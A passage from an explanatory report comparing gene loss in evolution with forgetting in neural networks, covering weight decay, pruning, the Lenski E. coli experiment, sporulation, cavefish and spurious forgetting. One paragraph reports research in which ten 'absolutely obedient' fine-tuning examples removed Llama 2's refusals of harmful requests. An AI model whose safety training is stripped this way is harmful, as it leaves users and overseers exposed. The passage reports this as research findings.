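The part of a new task's correction that falls along an old task's direction is zero when the two directions are 90 degrees apart and half the correction when they are 60 degrees apart. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) uses such angles to analyse longer sequences of tasks. Large models have an advantage because two random directions in a space with many dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. *Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) studied a linear model that learns one task and then a randomly rotated version of it, and found that with enough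 weights the model ends up good at both.

So in the linear model disuse by itself costs nothing, whereas a gene without selection always decays eventually.

### The half-life of an unused direction

Most large training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In AdamW, the usual training algorithm for language models, the rule is

new w = (1 − ηλ) × old w − η × (adjusted gradient)

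where λ sets the strength of the decay. If the gradient is zero in some direction, only the shrinking is left. After t steps

share of the original strength = (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ e^(−ηλt)

This is the formula for an unused gene with ηλ in place of the loss-of-function rate m, so the half-life is ln 2 / (ηλ). The table gives the half-life for some illustrative settings with a constant learning rate. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) describes a weight decay of 0.1 as standard in pretraining language models.

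| Learning rate η | Decay λ | Half-life in steps | Left after 10,000 steps | Left after 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 6,930,000 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 693,000 | 99% | 61% |
| 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,000 | 74% | 0.00003% |

Fine-tuning usually has a lower learning rate than pretraining and lasts for thousands of steps, while pretraining may last for hundreds of thousands of steps. Passive decay can therefore be substantial over a long pretraining run but negligible over a short fine-tuning run.

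After one half-life, a gene has an even chance of being broken, while a weight is certain to be half its former size. Shrinking doesn't change the direction of the weights, so a linear model that answers yes or no by the sign of its output would give the same answers with its weights halved, provided nothing else contributes to the output. Doubling the weights would restore the model completely.

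Depth speeds up the loss. If a signal passes through L unused layers and each shrinks it at the same rate, the output falls as e^(−Lηλt), just as a trait that needs n genes is lost n times as fast as any one of them. Ten such layers would cut the 23,000 steps to about 2,300. But the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in the middle row would still remove only about a tenth of the signal.

Sometimes rounding prevents decay entirely. Many developers store weights in bfloat16, a number format with only eight significant bits. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, explains that any change smaller than 1/512 of a weight is then rounded away. In the bottom row of the table, weight decay changes a weight by about 1/33,000 per step, so the stored weight would not change. Training software can avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the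 weights, in which small changes add up. Singh examined 12 open codebases for fine-tuning models that control robots, and in 9 of them a default or documented recipe kept no such copy. In 40 published models made with one of these recipes, a median of 22 per cent of the weights examined were still bit-for-bit identical to the originals.

### How far back the weights remember

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, describe the same shrinkage as a moving average. Later steps shrink each update, so the current weights are an average of past updates in which recent ones count most. The average reaches back about 1/(ηλ) steps, or 33,000 for the bottom row of the table. In tests with image classifiers and a small language model, the best value for this timescale was roughly constant when measured in passes through the training data, so λ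 should be about a tenth as large with ten times as much data.

Bergsma and colleagues found a different rule for language models, which usually see most of their training text only once. The best timescale, as a share of the whole run, falls as the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight rises. It is about the length of the run at one token per weight and about a hundredth of the run at 1,000. They note that the moving-average view is not strictly correct, because each update depends on the weights that earlier updates produced, but it predicted their results well.

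Suppose that an ability drops out of the training data halfway through pretraining, and that the learning rate rises during the first tenth of the run and then falls steadily to zero. By the end of the run, a direction that only this ability used would keep about 63 per cent of its strength if the decay timescale at the peak learning rate were 0.3 of the run, and less than a millionth if it were 0.01. Passive decay should be strongest in small models trained on far more text than their size would require, which developers now often train because they are cheaper to run.

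Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, made a similar calculation for real models by multiplying the factors (1 − ηλ) over all the steps of a run. For OLMo-7B, an open language model, the updates from the first 40 per cent of training had shrunk to nearly zero by the end. For Meta's Llama 3 with 405 billion weights, the same was true of the first 10 per cent, assuming a weight decay of 0.1. These models may still have kept what they learned early on, because later text would have renewed any ability that it also exercised. Forgetting can also be faster than the formula predicts, as it was for memorised test questions in smaller models that Bordt and colleagues trained. Those models forgot the questions even without weight decay.

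In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) also found that decay is only part of the explanation. They took finished models with 111 million to 3.9 billion weights and measured the loss on each batch of training text, in the order the model had seen it. The AdamW timescale largely determined which parts of the run the model had retained best. But early text had less influence than the moving average implied, so they had to add a correction for how far training had progressed. They think an update loses its usefulness when the rest of the network changes around it.

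The exponential law also depends on a choice that developers can change. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) got better results by weakening the decay over time, roughly as ω/t, where ω is a constant. If the learning rate stays constant, the strength of an unused direction between steps t₁ and t₂ then falls by a factor of about

(t₁/t₂)^ω

Under this rule, each doubling of the step count removes the same share, so decay slows as training goes on and has no fixed half-life.

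### Where the linear model fails

Real tasks rarely use separate weights. The loss of old skills during new training is usually called "catastrophic forgetting". Erden and Faltings (2025) criticise this name in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* because it suggests that unused knowledge gradually fades. They argue that training on the new task actively destroys the old knowledge. In the linear model, the cos θ term represents this effect, which can be large after a few steps, before weight decay has had much effect.

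In a deep network, keeping the tasks' inputs separate doesn't guarantee that earlier tasks are preserved. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, trained a simplified network on five tasks in turn. Their theory for a single layer agrees with the derivation above that features absent from the new task receive no gradient but fade under weight decay. When they added more layers, the network forgot some of the earlier tasks even though no two tasks shared any features. The old features had become stronger instead of fading, and the parts of the network that use them were apparently no longer adjusted to their strength.

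Unlike plain gradient descent, AdamW also divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients, so weights with small gradients move about as far as those with large ones. Suppose the gradient for two weights is always (3, 1). Plain gradient descent never moves them along the perpendicular direction, (1, −3). AdamW moves both weights by about the same amount, along (1, 1), which has a component along (1, −3). An ability that depends on that perpendicular direction therefore changes, even though task B's gradient has no component along it. *On Generalization of Adaptive Methods for Over-parameterized Linear Regression* (2020) found that such methods end up at a different solution from plain gradient descent. A weight whose gradient has always been exactly zero still doesn't move, except by weight decay.

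The same rescaling amplifies noise. Even if a weight's gradient is pure noise, with no consistent sign, AdamW still takes steps of roughly size η, and after t steps the weight has typically moved a distance of η√t. With η = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, this is 0.001. Over the same period, a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink a weight of 0.01 by only 0.0001, a tenth as much, and decay would need about a million steps to match the effect of noise. This comparison exaggerates the harm from noise, since random changes partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of weights, while decay pulls them all towards zero. Still, these random changes are probably the closest thing in a network to mutation, because they happen whether or not they are useful.

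Normalisation layers can cancel some of the decay. They rescale a signal to a standard size, so halving all the weights before such a layer doesn't change its output. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) shows that weight decay shrinks weights of this kind much more than others. It affects them mainly by raising their effective learning rate. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) discusses earlier work in which smaller weights have this effect, since a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. But normalisation protects an unused ability from decay only if the ability's signal reaches the normalisation layer alone. In most language models, each layer's output is first added to signals from other layers. If training maintains those signals while the unused one shrinks, rescaling the total won't restore their relative sizes.

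### What it costs to keep an ability

Weight decay affects used and unused weights alike, and so does mutation with genes. What differs is whether anything repairs the damage. Suppose that an ability appears in a share p of the training examples and uses a direction of its own, with inputs of length 1. Let w* be the ideal weight in that direction. Under plain gradient descent, the pull towards w* balances the decay when

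p × (w* − w) = λ × w

so the weight falls short of its ideal value by the fraction λ/(p + λ). When λ is much smaller than p, this is about λ/p, which has the same form as the balance u/s between mutation and selection. With λ = 0.1, an ability that appears in every example loses 9 per cent of its ideal strength, one that appears in a tenth of them loses half, and one that appears in a hundredth loses 91 per cent. AdamW rescales its gradients, so these numbers don't apply directly to language models. The general pattern also differs from genetics in one respect. Selection fails to maintain a gene at all once s falls below u, but a weight retains some of its strength as long as the ability appears in any examples.

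Weights can decay at different rates. Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, let a linear model learn a separate decay rate for each weight while it tracked a changing target. Of its 20 inputs, 15 were irrelevant to the target. The weights for these inputs settled at a decay rate of about 90 per cent per step, and the useful weights at about 2 per cent. Separate rates protect useful weights from the decay itself, whereas natural selection can only remove damaged genes after mutation has produced them.

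Selection achieves this removal through genetic deaths, which use up a population's surplus offspring. An organism's survival also doesn't show which of its genes helped. A gradient, by contrast, gives a direction for every weight at once, so correcting a million weights requires no more copies of the model than correcting one. Training does require data and computation. Bergsma and colleagues use the standard approximation in *Power Lines* that training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, or 48 billion operations per token for a model with eight billion weights. Neither process maintains something that has no effect on its measure of success, which is reproduction for selection and loss on the training data for a neural network.

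Evolution strategies train a model by making random changes to its weights, scoring the altered models, and moving the weights towards the changes that scored well. The random changes affect all the weights, so they could damage unused abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reported such losses, and a common explanation was that the weights had moved too far. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) disputes that explanation and attributes the losses to overfitting on the training set. With suitable settings, its models largely kept the abilities they were not being trained on, even though their weights had moved a long way. The distance the weights move is therefore a poor measure of how much ability a model has lost.

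### Pruning as the closest match to gene loss

Developers make models smaller by pruning them, which means setting some weights to zero or removing whole groups. To choose what to remove, many methods run a small sample of text, the calibration set, through the model. Wanda, for example, scores each weight by its size multiplied by the typical strength of the signal it receives, and removes those with the lowest scores. A weight that matters only for Korean will tend to get a low score if the calibration text is all English. In the experiments of *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025), the methods removed half of the weights from models with seven or eight billion, and the usual calibration set was 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each, or about 262,000 tokens in total.

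The calibration set acts much as selection does on genes, protecting the abilities it exercises and leaving the rest exposed to pruning. *Think Before You Prune* (2025) tested this on models trained to reason step by step. Calibrating with mathematical reasoning instead of general pretraining text preserved 7.1 to 8.4 per cent more accuracy on difficult mathematics. On easier school problems, calibrating with pretraining text lowered accuracy by only 3.3 per cent. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) also concludes that a calibration set has to cover each kind of ability the pruned model should keep.

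Some abilities also decline faster than others when weights are removed. When *GRASPrune* (2026) removed whole groups of weights without retraining, scores on school mathematics quickly fell to almost zero, while scores on simple reading and science questions declined gradually. One possible reason is that a solution with several steps fails if any step goes wrong, just as a trait that needs many genes can be lost if any one of them stops working. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

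Some of the weights that pruning removes were never part of an ability. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that 24 per cent of the internal units examined in a small language model were nearly unused after training with an older form of weight decay, compared with 0.9 per cent after training with AdamW. Developers can delete such units without losing any ability, or training on a related task can put them to use. The number of weights removed is therefore a poor measure of how much ability has been lost, much as a count of broken genes can overstate the loss in a fish with spare copies.

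Pruning resembles gene loss more closely than weight decay does because it disables particular parts completely. A zeroed weight, unlike a shrunken one, keeps no trace of its former value. But mutations occur at random and take many generations to spread, whereas pruning removes selected parts all at once. Developers also prune to reduce the memory and computation a model needs, while a gene that decays through neutral mutations gives its carriers no such benefit.

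## Are unused functions lost through neglect, or because losing them pays?

Losing genes can benefit an organism, much as pruning reduces the compute a model needs to run. In the 1960s Sol Spiegelman's group bred Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, only for how fast it copied itself, and supplied the enzyme it needed for copying. *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli* (Cooper, 2000) reports that the virus lost 83 per cent of its genome and its ability to infect. A shorter genome takes less time to copy, so viruses without the unneeded genes outbred the rest.

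In antagonistic pleiotropy, an unused function disappears because the mutation that damages it is beneficial in the current environment. (In a neural network, the nearest equivalent is a weight change that improves one skill at the expense of another.) In mutation accumulation, by contrast, the damaging mutation is neutral. The organism loses the function either way, so we can't tell the cause from the loss alone.

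### What each explanation predicts

Neutral mutations become fixed at the rate they arise. If neglect is the cause, unused functions should therefore disappear at a steady average rate, regardless of how well the population is adapting. Separate populations should lose different functions, because genes would break at random. A population with a hundred times the usual mutation rate should lose unused functions much faster.

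If losing unused functions is beneficial, the losses should accompany beneficial mutations. A population in a new environment usually adapts fast at first and then more slowly, so most losses should happen early. Populations in identical environments will often benefit from the same mutations, so they should lose the same functions. The mutation rate should have little effect on the losses, as long as beneficial mutations are common enough in every population.

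Hitchhiking complicates these predictions. Bacteria reproduce by dividing, so a neutral or slightly harmful mutation can spread because it is in the same cell as a very beneficial one. Such losses would also come early, but they should differ between populations.

### Twelve flasks of glucose

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one strain. Each lives in 10 millilitres of a simple medium with a little glucose, the only food in it that the ancestor could use. Every day researchers move a hundredth of each culture to a fresh flask, where the bacteria double between six and seven times before the glucose runs out. They freeze samples every 500 generations, so they can revive the ancestor and compare it with its descendants. Several populations acquired faults in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold. Researchers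 can use these populations, called mutators, to test the prediction about mutation rates.

In a study published in 2000, Cooper and Lenski measured how the bacteria's ability to use different foods changed over 20,000 generations. They used plates with 95 foods and a dye that responds to respiration, the process by which cells get energy from food, and got usable results for 64 of the foods. Across the populations as a group, respiration had fallen on nine foods by generation 2,000 and on 16 by generation 10,000, and the number was still 16 at generation 20,000. Fitness on glucose followed a similar course, rising only about a tenth as fast in the last 5,000 generations as in the first 5,000.

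Three populations had been mutators for most of the experiment. They could use a slightly narrower range of foods than the others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Because the losses occurred early, were similar across populations and hardly depended on the mutation rate, Cooper and Lenski concluded that antagonistic pleiotropy was the main cause.

Simple arithmetic supports the view that selection favoured the early losses. *The Origins of Specialization* (Cooper, 2014) gives the ancestor's mutation rate as about one per thousand genomes per generation. At that rate, each population should fix no more than about two neutral mutations in the first 2,000 generations, far too few to damage nine functions in most of the 12 populations. But the number of affected foods exaggerates the number of separate losses. Three of the foods on which Cooper found parallel declines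 are pairs of amino acids that enter the cell through the same transporter, so one mutation could have affected all three.

### Why growth gave a different answer

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the respiration test on the frozen bacteria, adding samples from generation 50,000. They again found declines on most foods. They also found a decline on glucose, even though the bacteria had become about 70 per cent fitter on it by generation 20,000. Cooper and Lenski had excluded glucose from their analysis because the bacteria were adapting to it, so they missed this sign that the test might not track fitness. One population had evolved the ability to live on citrate, another ingredient of the medium, yet its respiration on citrate was no higher than that of populations that couldn't use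 it.

Leiby and Marx then measured growth directly, in shaken plates with nearly the same medium as the long-term experiment. They mostly chose foods on which the respiration test had shown parallel declines, which should have made losses easier to find. Even so, at generation 20,000 the evolved bacteria grew faster than the ancestor in 165 combinations of strain and food and more slowly in 99. By generation 50,000, they grew faster in 119 and more slowly in 167.

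The respiration and growth tests often disagreed about the same bacteria. In 156 of 702 combinations, the cells respired but did not grow. Even after excluding these and a few cases of growth without respiration, respiration explained only 18 per cent of the variation in growth rate. Leiby and Marx think the evolved bacteria had become worse at changing the dye under the conditions of the respiration test, whatever food they were given. The bacteria had evolved in shaken flasks, but the respiration plates stand still, so oxygen can run short.

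An error like this is hard to notice because it produces the results that one of the two explanations predicts. If adaptation to the flasks changed how all 12 populations handle the dye, the readings will fall early and in parallel, as antagonistic pleiotropy predicts, even on foods that the bacteria still use well. Testing an ability the bacteria certainly have, in this case growth on glucose, would have exposed the problem.

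Growth rate is a better measure, but it also has limits. Leiby and Marx supplied each food at about 36 times the concentration of glucose in the long-term flasks. Visher and Boots (2020), in *The problem of mediocre generalists*, warn that such rich conditions can hide disadvantages that matter when food is scarce. Leiby and Marx also used "no growth" to mean no growth within 48 hours. The ancestor didn't grow on succinate or malate in that time, but it did when given more than 100 hours.

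### The losses in the mutator lines

The totals combine lines with ordinary mutation rates and lines with high ones, and the two groups differ greatly. The table separates them, using Leiby and Marx's counts for each.

| Generation and mutation rate | Faster than the ancestor | Slower than the ancestor | Share slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000, ordinary | 118 | 58 | 33% |
| 20,000, high | 47 | 41 | 47% |
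| 50,000, ordinary | 80 | 52 | 39% |
| 50,000, high | 39 | 115 | 75% |

After 50,000 generations on glucose, the lines with ordinary mutation rates grew faster than their ancestor on more foods than they grew slower on. Most of the decline was in the mutators, which have high mutation rates, as mutation accumulation predicts. Five of the seven mutator strains had become slower on almost every food other than glucose. One of the two exceptions had become a mutator late. The other belongs to a lineage that feeds on material from the dead cells of another lineage in its flask, so selection probably still maintains its ability to use other foods.

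The bacteria excrete acetate, so the flasks contain more than glucose. By generation 20,000, the most widespread improvement was in growth on acetate. Other improvements may be side effects of mutations that help with life in the flask generally. An organism can still be using a function that looks unused to the experimenter.

The case for neglect has weak points as well. If neglect were the cause, growth should have declined more on foods that need many genes of their own, because those genes offer more places for damaging mutations. Leiby and Marx found no significant relation. They also point out that antagonistic pleiotropy need not produce the same losses in every population, since populations may adapt through different mutations, or the same mutation may have different side effects in different genetic backgrounds. To settle the cause of a particular loss, researchers would have to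 isolate the mutation responsible and measure its effects alone.

Mutators might also have lost more functions because they adapted faster and so accumulated more side effects of adaptation. Cooper found no significant difference in fitness on glucose between the mutators and the other lines at generation 20,000, but most of the damage appeared later.

In his 2014 commentary, Cooper accepted that respiration is a less reliable guide to fitness than growth rate, and that mutation accumulation was turning the mutators into glucose specialists. He still attributed the early losses to antagonistic pleiotropy. Both explanations can hold because a beneficial mutation can spread through a large population within a few hundred generations, while damage from neutral mutations takes far longer to build up. A short experiment will therefore mostly show losses caused by beneficial mutations.

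### Damaged functions that returned in the cold

Leiby and Marx also used the mutator lines to examine what had gone wrong when a function was lost. One line had 627 single-letter mutations by generation 40,000, and 513 of them altered a protein. Such changes often make a protein less stable without destroying it, and an unstable protein may hold its shape better at a lower temperature. So the researchers grew the bacteria at 30°C instead of the usual 37°C.

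At generation 50,000, mutator strains had completely stopped growing on a food in 61 cases. Cooling to 30°C restored growth in 35 of these, compared with only 6 of 23 in the lines with ordinary mutation rates. On foods the mutators could still use, cooling also raised their growth rate relative to the ancestor in 98 cases and lowered it in 37, although they had spent 50,000 generations at 37°C. In the lines with ordinary mutation rates, rises and falls were about equal.

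Accumulated damage to proteins is a more likely explanation for the mutators' sensitivity to heat than the repair fault itself, because the mutators at generation 20,000 had the fault but did not show this pattern.

More than half of the mutators' complete losses occurred only at 37°C. The genes still produced something that could work, and the function could return without a new mutation. In the terms this report uses for AI models, these functions were degraded, not erased. For the other 26 cases, the experiment doesn't show whether the gene was badly damaged or missing.

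### Ribose, a loss that pays

The bacteria in the *E. coli* experiment benefited most clearly from losing the ability to use ribose, a sugar that their ancestor could live on. By generation 500, cells unable to use ribose had taken over seven of the 12 populations. By generation 2,000, they made up 97 to 100 per cent of every population.

Cooper first took this parallel loss as a sign of selection, but then noticed that the ancestor also kept producing cells that couldn't use ribose. Using 56 fresh cultures, he estimated the rate at 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ per cell per generation. Ordinary single-letter mutations would hit the ribose genes' roughly 7,000 DNA letters at only about 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ per generation, and usually wouldn't disable the genes. Parallel losses can therefore happen simply because a gene breaks unusually easily, and Cooper cites another *E. coli* experiment in which this happened.

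The cause is a mobile piece of DNA called IS150, which can insert copies of itself elsewhere in the genome. In this strain, one copy sits right beside the ribose genes. Cooper proposes that a second copy lands within or beyond these genes, and the DNA then recombines between the two copies, deleting everything between them. All 18 deletions that he and his colleagues examined, 11 from the evolving populations and seven from fresh mutants, began exactly at the edge of the original IS150. Even the smallest deletion in the evolved bacteria removed the switch that turns the ribose genes on, along with the first gene and part of the next, so cooling can't restore the lost function.

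To test whether the loss was also beneficial, Cooper grew each of the seven fresh mutants in competition with the ancestor on glucose. As far as anyone knew, they differed from it only in the ribose deletion. The mutants were on average 1.4 per cent fitter, with a margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. The reason is unclear. Deletions of 2,000 and 7,000 letters gave about the same benefit, so having less DNA to copy can't explain it. The benefit more likely comes from switching off the ribose genes.

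Cooper then calculated how long such mutants would take to reach half of a population. With selection alone, starting from a single mutant cell among 30 million:

log₂(30,000,000) / 0.014 ≈ 1,770 generations

With mutation alone, the half-life formula for unused genes gives ln 2 / (5.4 × 10⁻⁵), or about 12,800 generations. (Cooper's own version of this calculation gives 18,500.) With both, mutants already make up 0.0512 per cent of the population after the first day, and selection needs only

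log₂(1 / 0.000512) / 0.014 ≈ 780 generations

Several populations lost the ribose genes even faster, probably because of hitchhiking. Other mutations that each raised fitness by about 10 per cent were spreading during the same period. When one of these arose in a cell that had lost its ribose genes, the deletion spread with it. In a few populations, one arose in a cell that still had the genes, and such cells temporarily became more common again.

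Losing the ribose genes thus benefited *E. coli*, but the benefit alone would have acted too slowly to explain the loss. *E. coli* has lost the same genes in other experiments on glucose, and *Emerging Adaptive Strategies Under Temperature Fluctuations in a Laboratory Evolution Experiment* attributes this to the same combination of a benefit and a high mutation rate.

### Broken genes in yeast

Ribose might be an unusual case. *Loss-of-function mutations are main drivers of adaptations during short-term evolution* (Klim, Zielenkiewicz and Kaczanowski, 2024) uses data from 65 evolution experiments with yeast. It compares the rate of mutations that create a premature stop signal, and so usually disable a gene, with the rate of silent mutations. This is the same idea as dN/dS, restricted to the most destructive changes.

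The stop-signal rate was significantly higher than the silent rate in 17 of the 55 experiments with enough data, lower in 7 and statistically indistinguishable in 31. Most yeast genes are useful, and Klim and colleagues estimate that selection removes at least 80 per cent of premature stop signals. If the rest were neutral, the stop-signal rate would be at most 0.2 times the silent rate. Equal rates, which would normally suggest that the mutations are neutral, therefore imply that about four fifths of the broken genes observed had spread because breaking them helped.

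That argument assumes that silent mutations are neutral, which a recent yeast study disputes. So Klim and colleagues also deleted five genes that had broken repeatedly in their own experiments. The strains without these genes outcompeted normal yeast under the conditions of those experiments, but most were outcompeted in standard laboratory culture. The strain without *URE2* outcompeted normal yeast only when both the medium and the culture method matched the original experiments. Whether losing a gene is beneficial can depend on small details of the environment.

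### Bacteria that stop making spores

When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn into a spore, a dormant cell that survives heat, radiation and long starvation. It often loses this ability in laboratories where food is plentiful. *The Roles of Mutation Accumulation and Selection in Loss of Sporulation* (2007) reports that the buildup of neutral mutations was enough to explain the loss in four of five experimental populations, and found evidence that selection had contributed in the fifth. Making a spore takes many genes, so mutations can disable the process in many ways.

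But unused functions aren't always lost. In *Rampant loss of social traits during domestication of a Bacillus subtilis*, a wild strain grown in a rich medium lost other traits but could still make spores.

Spore production in one bacterium declined much too fast for neglect to explain it. Sagarin, Ouanemalay and colleagues (2025), in *Phosphorelay changes and plasticity underlie the life history evolution of Bacillus subtilis*, transferred four cultures to fresh food every 56 hours for about 110 generations. Spore production had already dropped by the fourth transfer. The researchers sequenced five strains with reduced spore production, and all five had mutations in the chain of signals that starts the process. Four had separate mutations in the same gene, *kinA*. Neutral mutations could not have become so common in 110 generations in cultures that grew to billions of cells. The mutants probably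 had an advantage because a cell that doesn't become a spore can start growing as soon as new food arrives.

These mutations affected whether cells began making spores, while the genes for building spores seem to have remained largely intact. As with the heat-sensitive bacteria, much of what the function needs was still there. Spore production had fallen but not stopped, and a minority of cells with no detected mutations still made spores readily.

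If bacteria never make spores, the genes for building them might seem to cost nothing. But a cell copies its whole genome each time it divides. Karakoç, Shoemaker and Lennon (2026), in *Evolutionary bioenergetics of sporulation*, calculated whether this small expense is enough for selection to favour deleting the genes. They compared how often beneficial deletions and neutral single-letter changes should reach fixation:

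deletions / neutral changes = [2Ns / (1 − e^(−2Ns))] × (deletion rate / single-letter mutation rate)

Here s is the advantage of a deletion, and N is the population size that determines the strength of drift. The part in square brackets is how many times more likely a beneficial mutation is than a neutral one to reach fixation. In *Bacillus*, deletions arise at 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per site per generation and single-letter mutations at 3.35 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the ratio is 0.36 without selection. The ratio rises above 1 once 2Ns is greater than about 2.6. Using published estimates of N, Karakoç and colleagues found that deletions of about 1,000 letters, the length of a typical gene, pass this threshold.

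The comparison probably understates the role of deletions, because removing a whole gene always disables it, while many single-letter changes do no harm. But it is calculated from energy use and mutation rates, and nobody observed these deletions spreading. A competition like Cooper's could not detect such an advantage. In a population with an N of ten million, selection could favour a deletion with an s of only about 0.00001 per cent, far below his margin of error. A loss that looks neutral in the laboratory may therefore still be advantageous over millions of generations.

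### Why cavefish lost their eyes

The evidence is less direct for animals. Karakoç and colleagues mention growing evidence that selection can favour the loss of eyes in cavefish, especially because unused organs consume energy. Cooper describes two other possible advantages of losing eyes. Eyes may be a risk in the dark because they are easily injured or infected, and growing smaller eyes may leave more resources for other senses.

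The gene counts also make one form of neglect, the decay of vision genes, an unlikely cause of the Pachón fish's blindness. Nearly all of its vision genes are still intact, so changes in how the eye develops must have come first. Those changes could have spread because they were beneficial or because natural selection didn't remove them.

Both explanations are consistent with fish going blind in many caves. Borowsky's crosses showed that different genes had broken in different caves. Selection against eyes could have favoured whichever damaging mutation arose first in each cave, but an eye depends on so many genes that neglect alone could also eventually blind every population through different mutations. The cave populations are young, which favours selection, since neutral mutations take a long time to arise and spread. Measuring how much eyes reduce a fish's fitness in the dark, as Cooper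 did for the ribose genes on glucose, would provide stronger evidence.

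## What happens to a model's skills when training moves on to something else?

Living things may lose an unused function because nothing maintains it or because losing it is beneficial. A neural network can also lose a skill because later training overwrites the weights behind it, a problem Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in 1989 as catastrophic forgetting. Sometimes the skill only seems to be gone. According to *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026), other researchers found around 1989 that small networks kept traces of what they seemed to have forgotten.

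Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, trained a language model with only two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000, which keeps only the last three digits of a sum. With each new task, the model's accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then repeated the experiment, but before each new task they had the current model write out examples of the earlier tasks and added these to the training data. This method, called replay, preserved all four skills, so the model must have had room for all of them.

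Ordinary training does nothing to make a network preserve its earlier abilities, so Erden and Faltings prefer to call the loss of those abilities "destructive adaptation".

### Skills that were still there

A sudden drop in performance does not prove that the new training destroyed anything. For *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six facts such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They pretrained a language model on statements about 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people (Task 0). In Task 1, the model had to learn about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of Task 1, its accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent.

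Passive decay is far too slow to explain this. At the learning rate used, a weight decay of 0.1 would shrink an unused weight by less than 0.01% in 150 steps.

To find out whether the facts had survived, Zheng and colleagues ran a relearning test on copies of the model saved at many points in training. They trained each copy for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. A model without the facts about the people in the second half should have scored close to zero. Recovered accuracy was nearly 100 per cent for the copy saved after 150 steps of Task 1 and 96 per cent for the copy saved at the end. So nearly all of the apparent loss was what they call spurious forgetting, in which the model still has the facts but no longer applies them to the questions. The missing four points may be a real loss.

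They saw a similar pattern with safety training. Llama 2, a chat model from Meta, refused every harmful request in a standard test. After training on ten examples that told it to be absolutely obedient, it refused none. Training it on ten refusals of harmful requests then brought its refusal rate back to about 99 per cent. This is weaker evidence than the invented biographies, because refusing is easy to learn. A model with no earlier safety training might also refuse nearly everything after ten such examples.

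In an earlier study, *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside small models for skills that seemed to be lost. The models had known abilities, some of which the researchers had written directly into the weights. One model could count how often one letter occurred in a string. They fine-tuned it to count a different letter, using strings in which the two counts always differed by the same number. The model could therefore get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding a constant, and it tended to learn shortcuts of this kind.

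Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. Deleting a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper, and the old skill then worked again. A few steps of training on the original task also restored the skill. They found supporting evidence in a model trained on simple children's stories. But they fine-tuned with learning rates well below those of pretraining, and the wrapper appeared when the new task could use an old skill. More aggressive training on an unrelated task might do more damage to the old skill.

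### Why old facts disappear together and then return

Palit and colleagues explain how a model can stop recalling thousands of facts at once without erasing them. They also used invented people, but split them into two sets whose answers came from different groups. For example, people in set A came from one group of cities and people in set B from another. After the model had learned both sets, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's group. Recall of the A facts collapsed, then partly recovered as training continued on the same new people, even though this training included no A facts. After that, recall slowly declined.

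Their explanation uses a simplified network in which every fact has a key, a list of numbers that stands for the question:

key = √α × (part shared by all facts) + √(1 − α) × (part specific to this fact)

In a space with many dimensions the specific parts are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α. This α plays the role that cos θ played in the linear model. Every correction for a new fact also moves the network's internal signal for each old fact, and the total is

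movement of each old signal ≈ −α × (average error on the new facts)

where each error has a direction as well as a size. If the new answers come from both groups, the errors mostly cancel. If they all come from B's group, the errors agree, and the signals for all the old facts shift together. The model now favours B's cities for everybody. Yet even at the lowest point, most of the A facts still ranked their correct answer first among A's own answers.

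The recovery depends on a normalisation layer, which keeps the total size of the signal fixed. As the shared shift grows, the part of the signal that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. This eventually interferes with the new facts too, so further training reverses the shift and the old facts become readable again. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the slow decline.

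Palit and colleagues tested this in a transformer, the type of network behind language models, by subtracting the average change from its outputs for the A facts. The collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then tracked how well OLMo 2, an open language model with about a billion weights, recalled facts it had already learned. When they trained it on random facts about invented people, its recall of the old facts went through the same collapse, recovery and decline. When they trained it on the makers of real products, that recall didn't recover, even after the model had learned every new fact.

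The old facts were mostly still there in that case too. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of them, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Palit and colleagues think the shift persisted because it stayed useful, since the kind of product gives a hint about the kind of manufacturer. They tested only one pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that a lasting drop in performance does not prove erasure.

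### An ability that fades while training goes well

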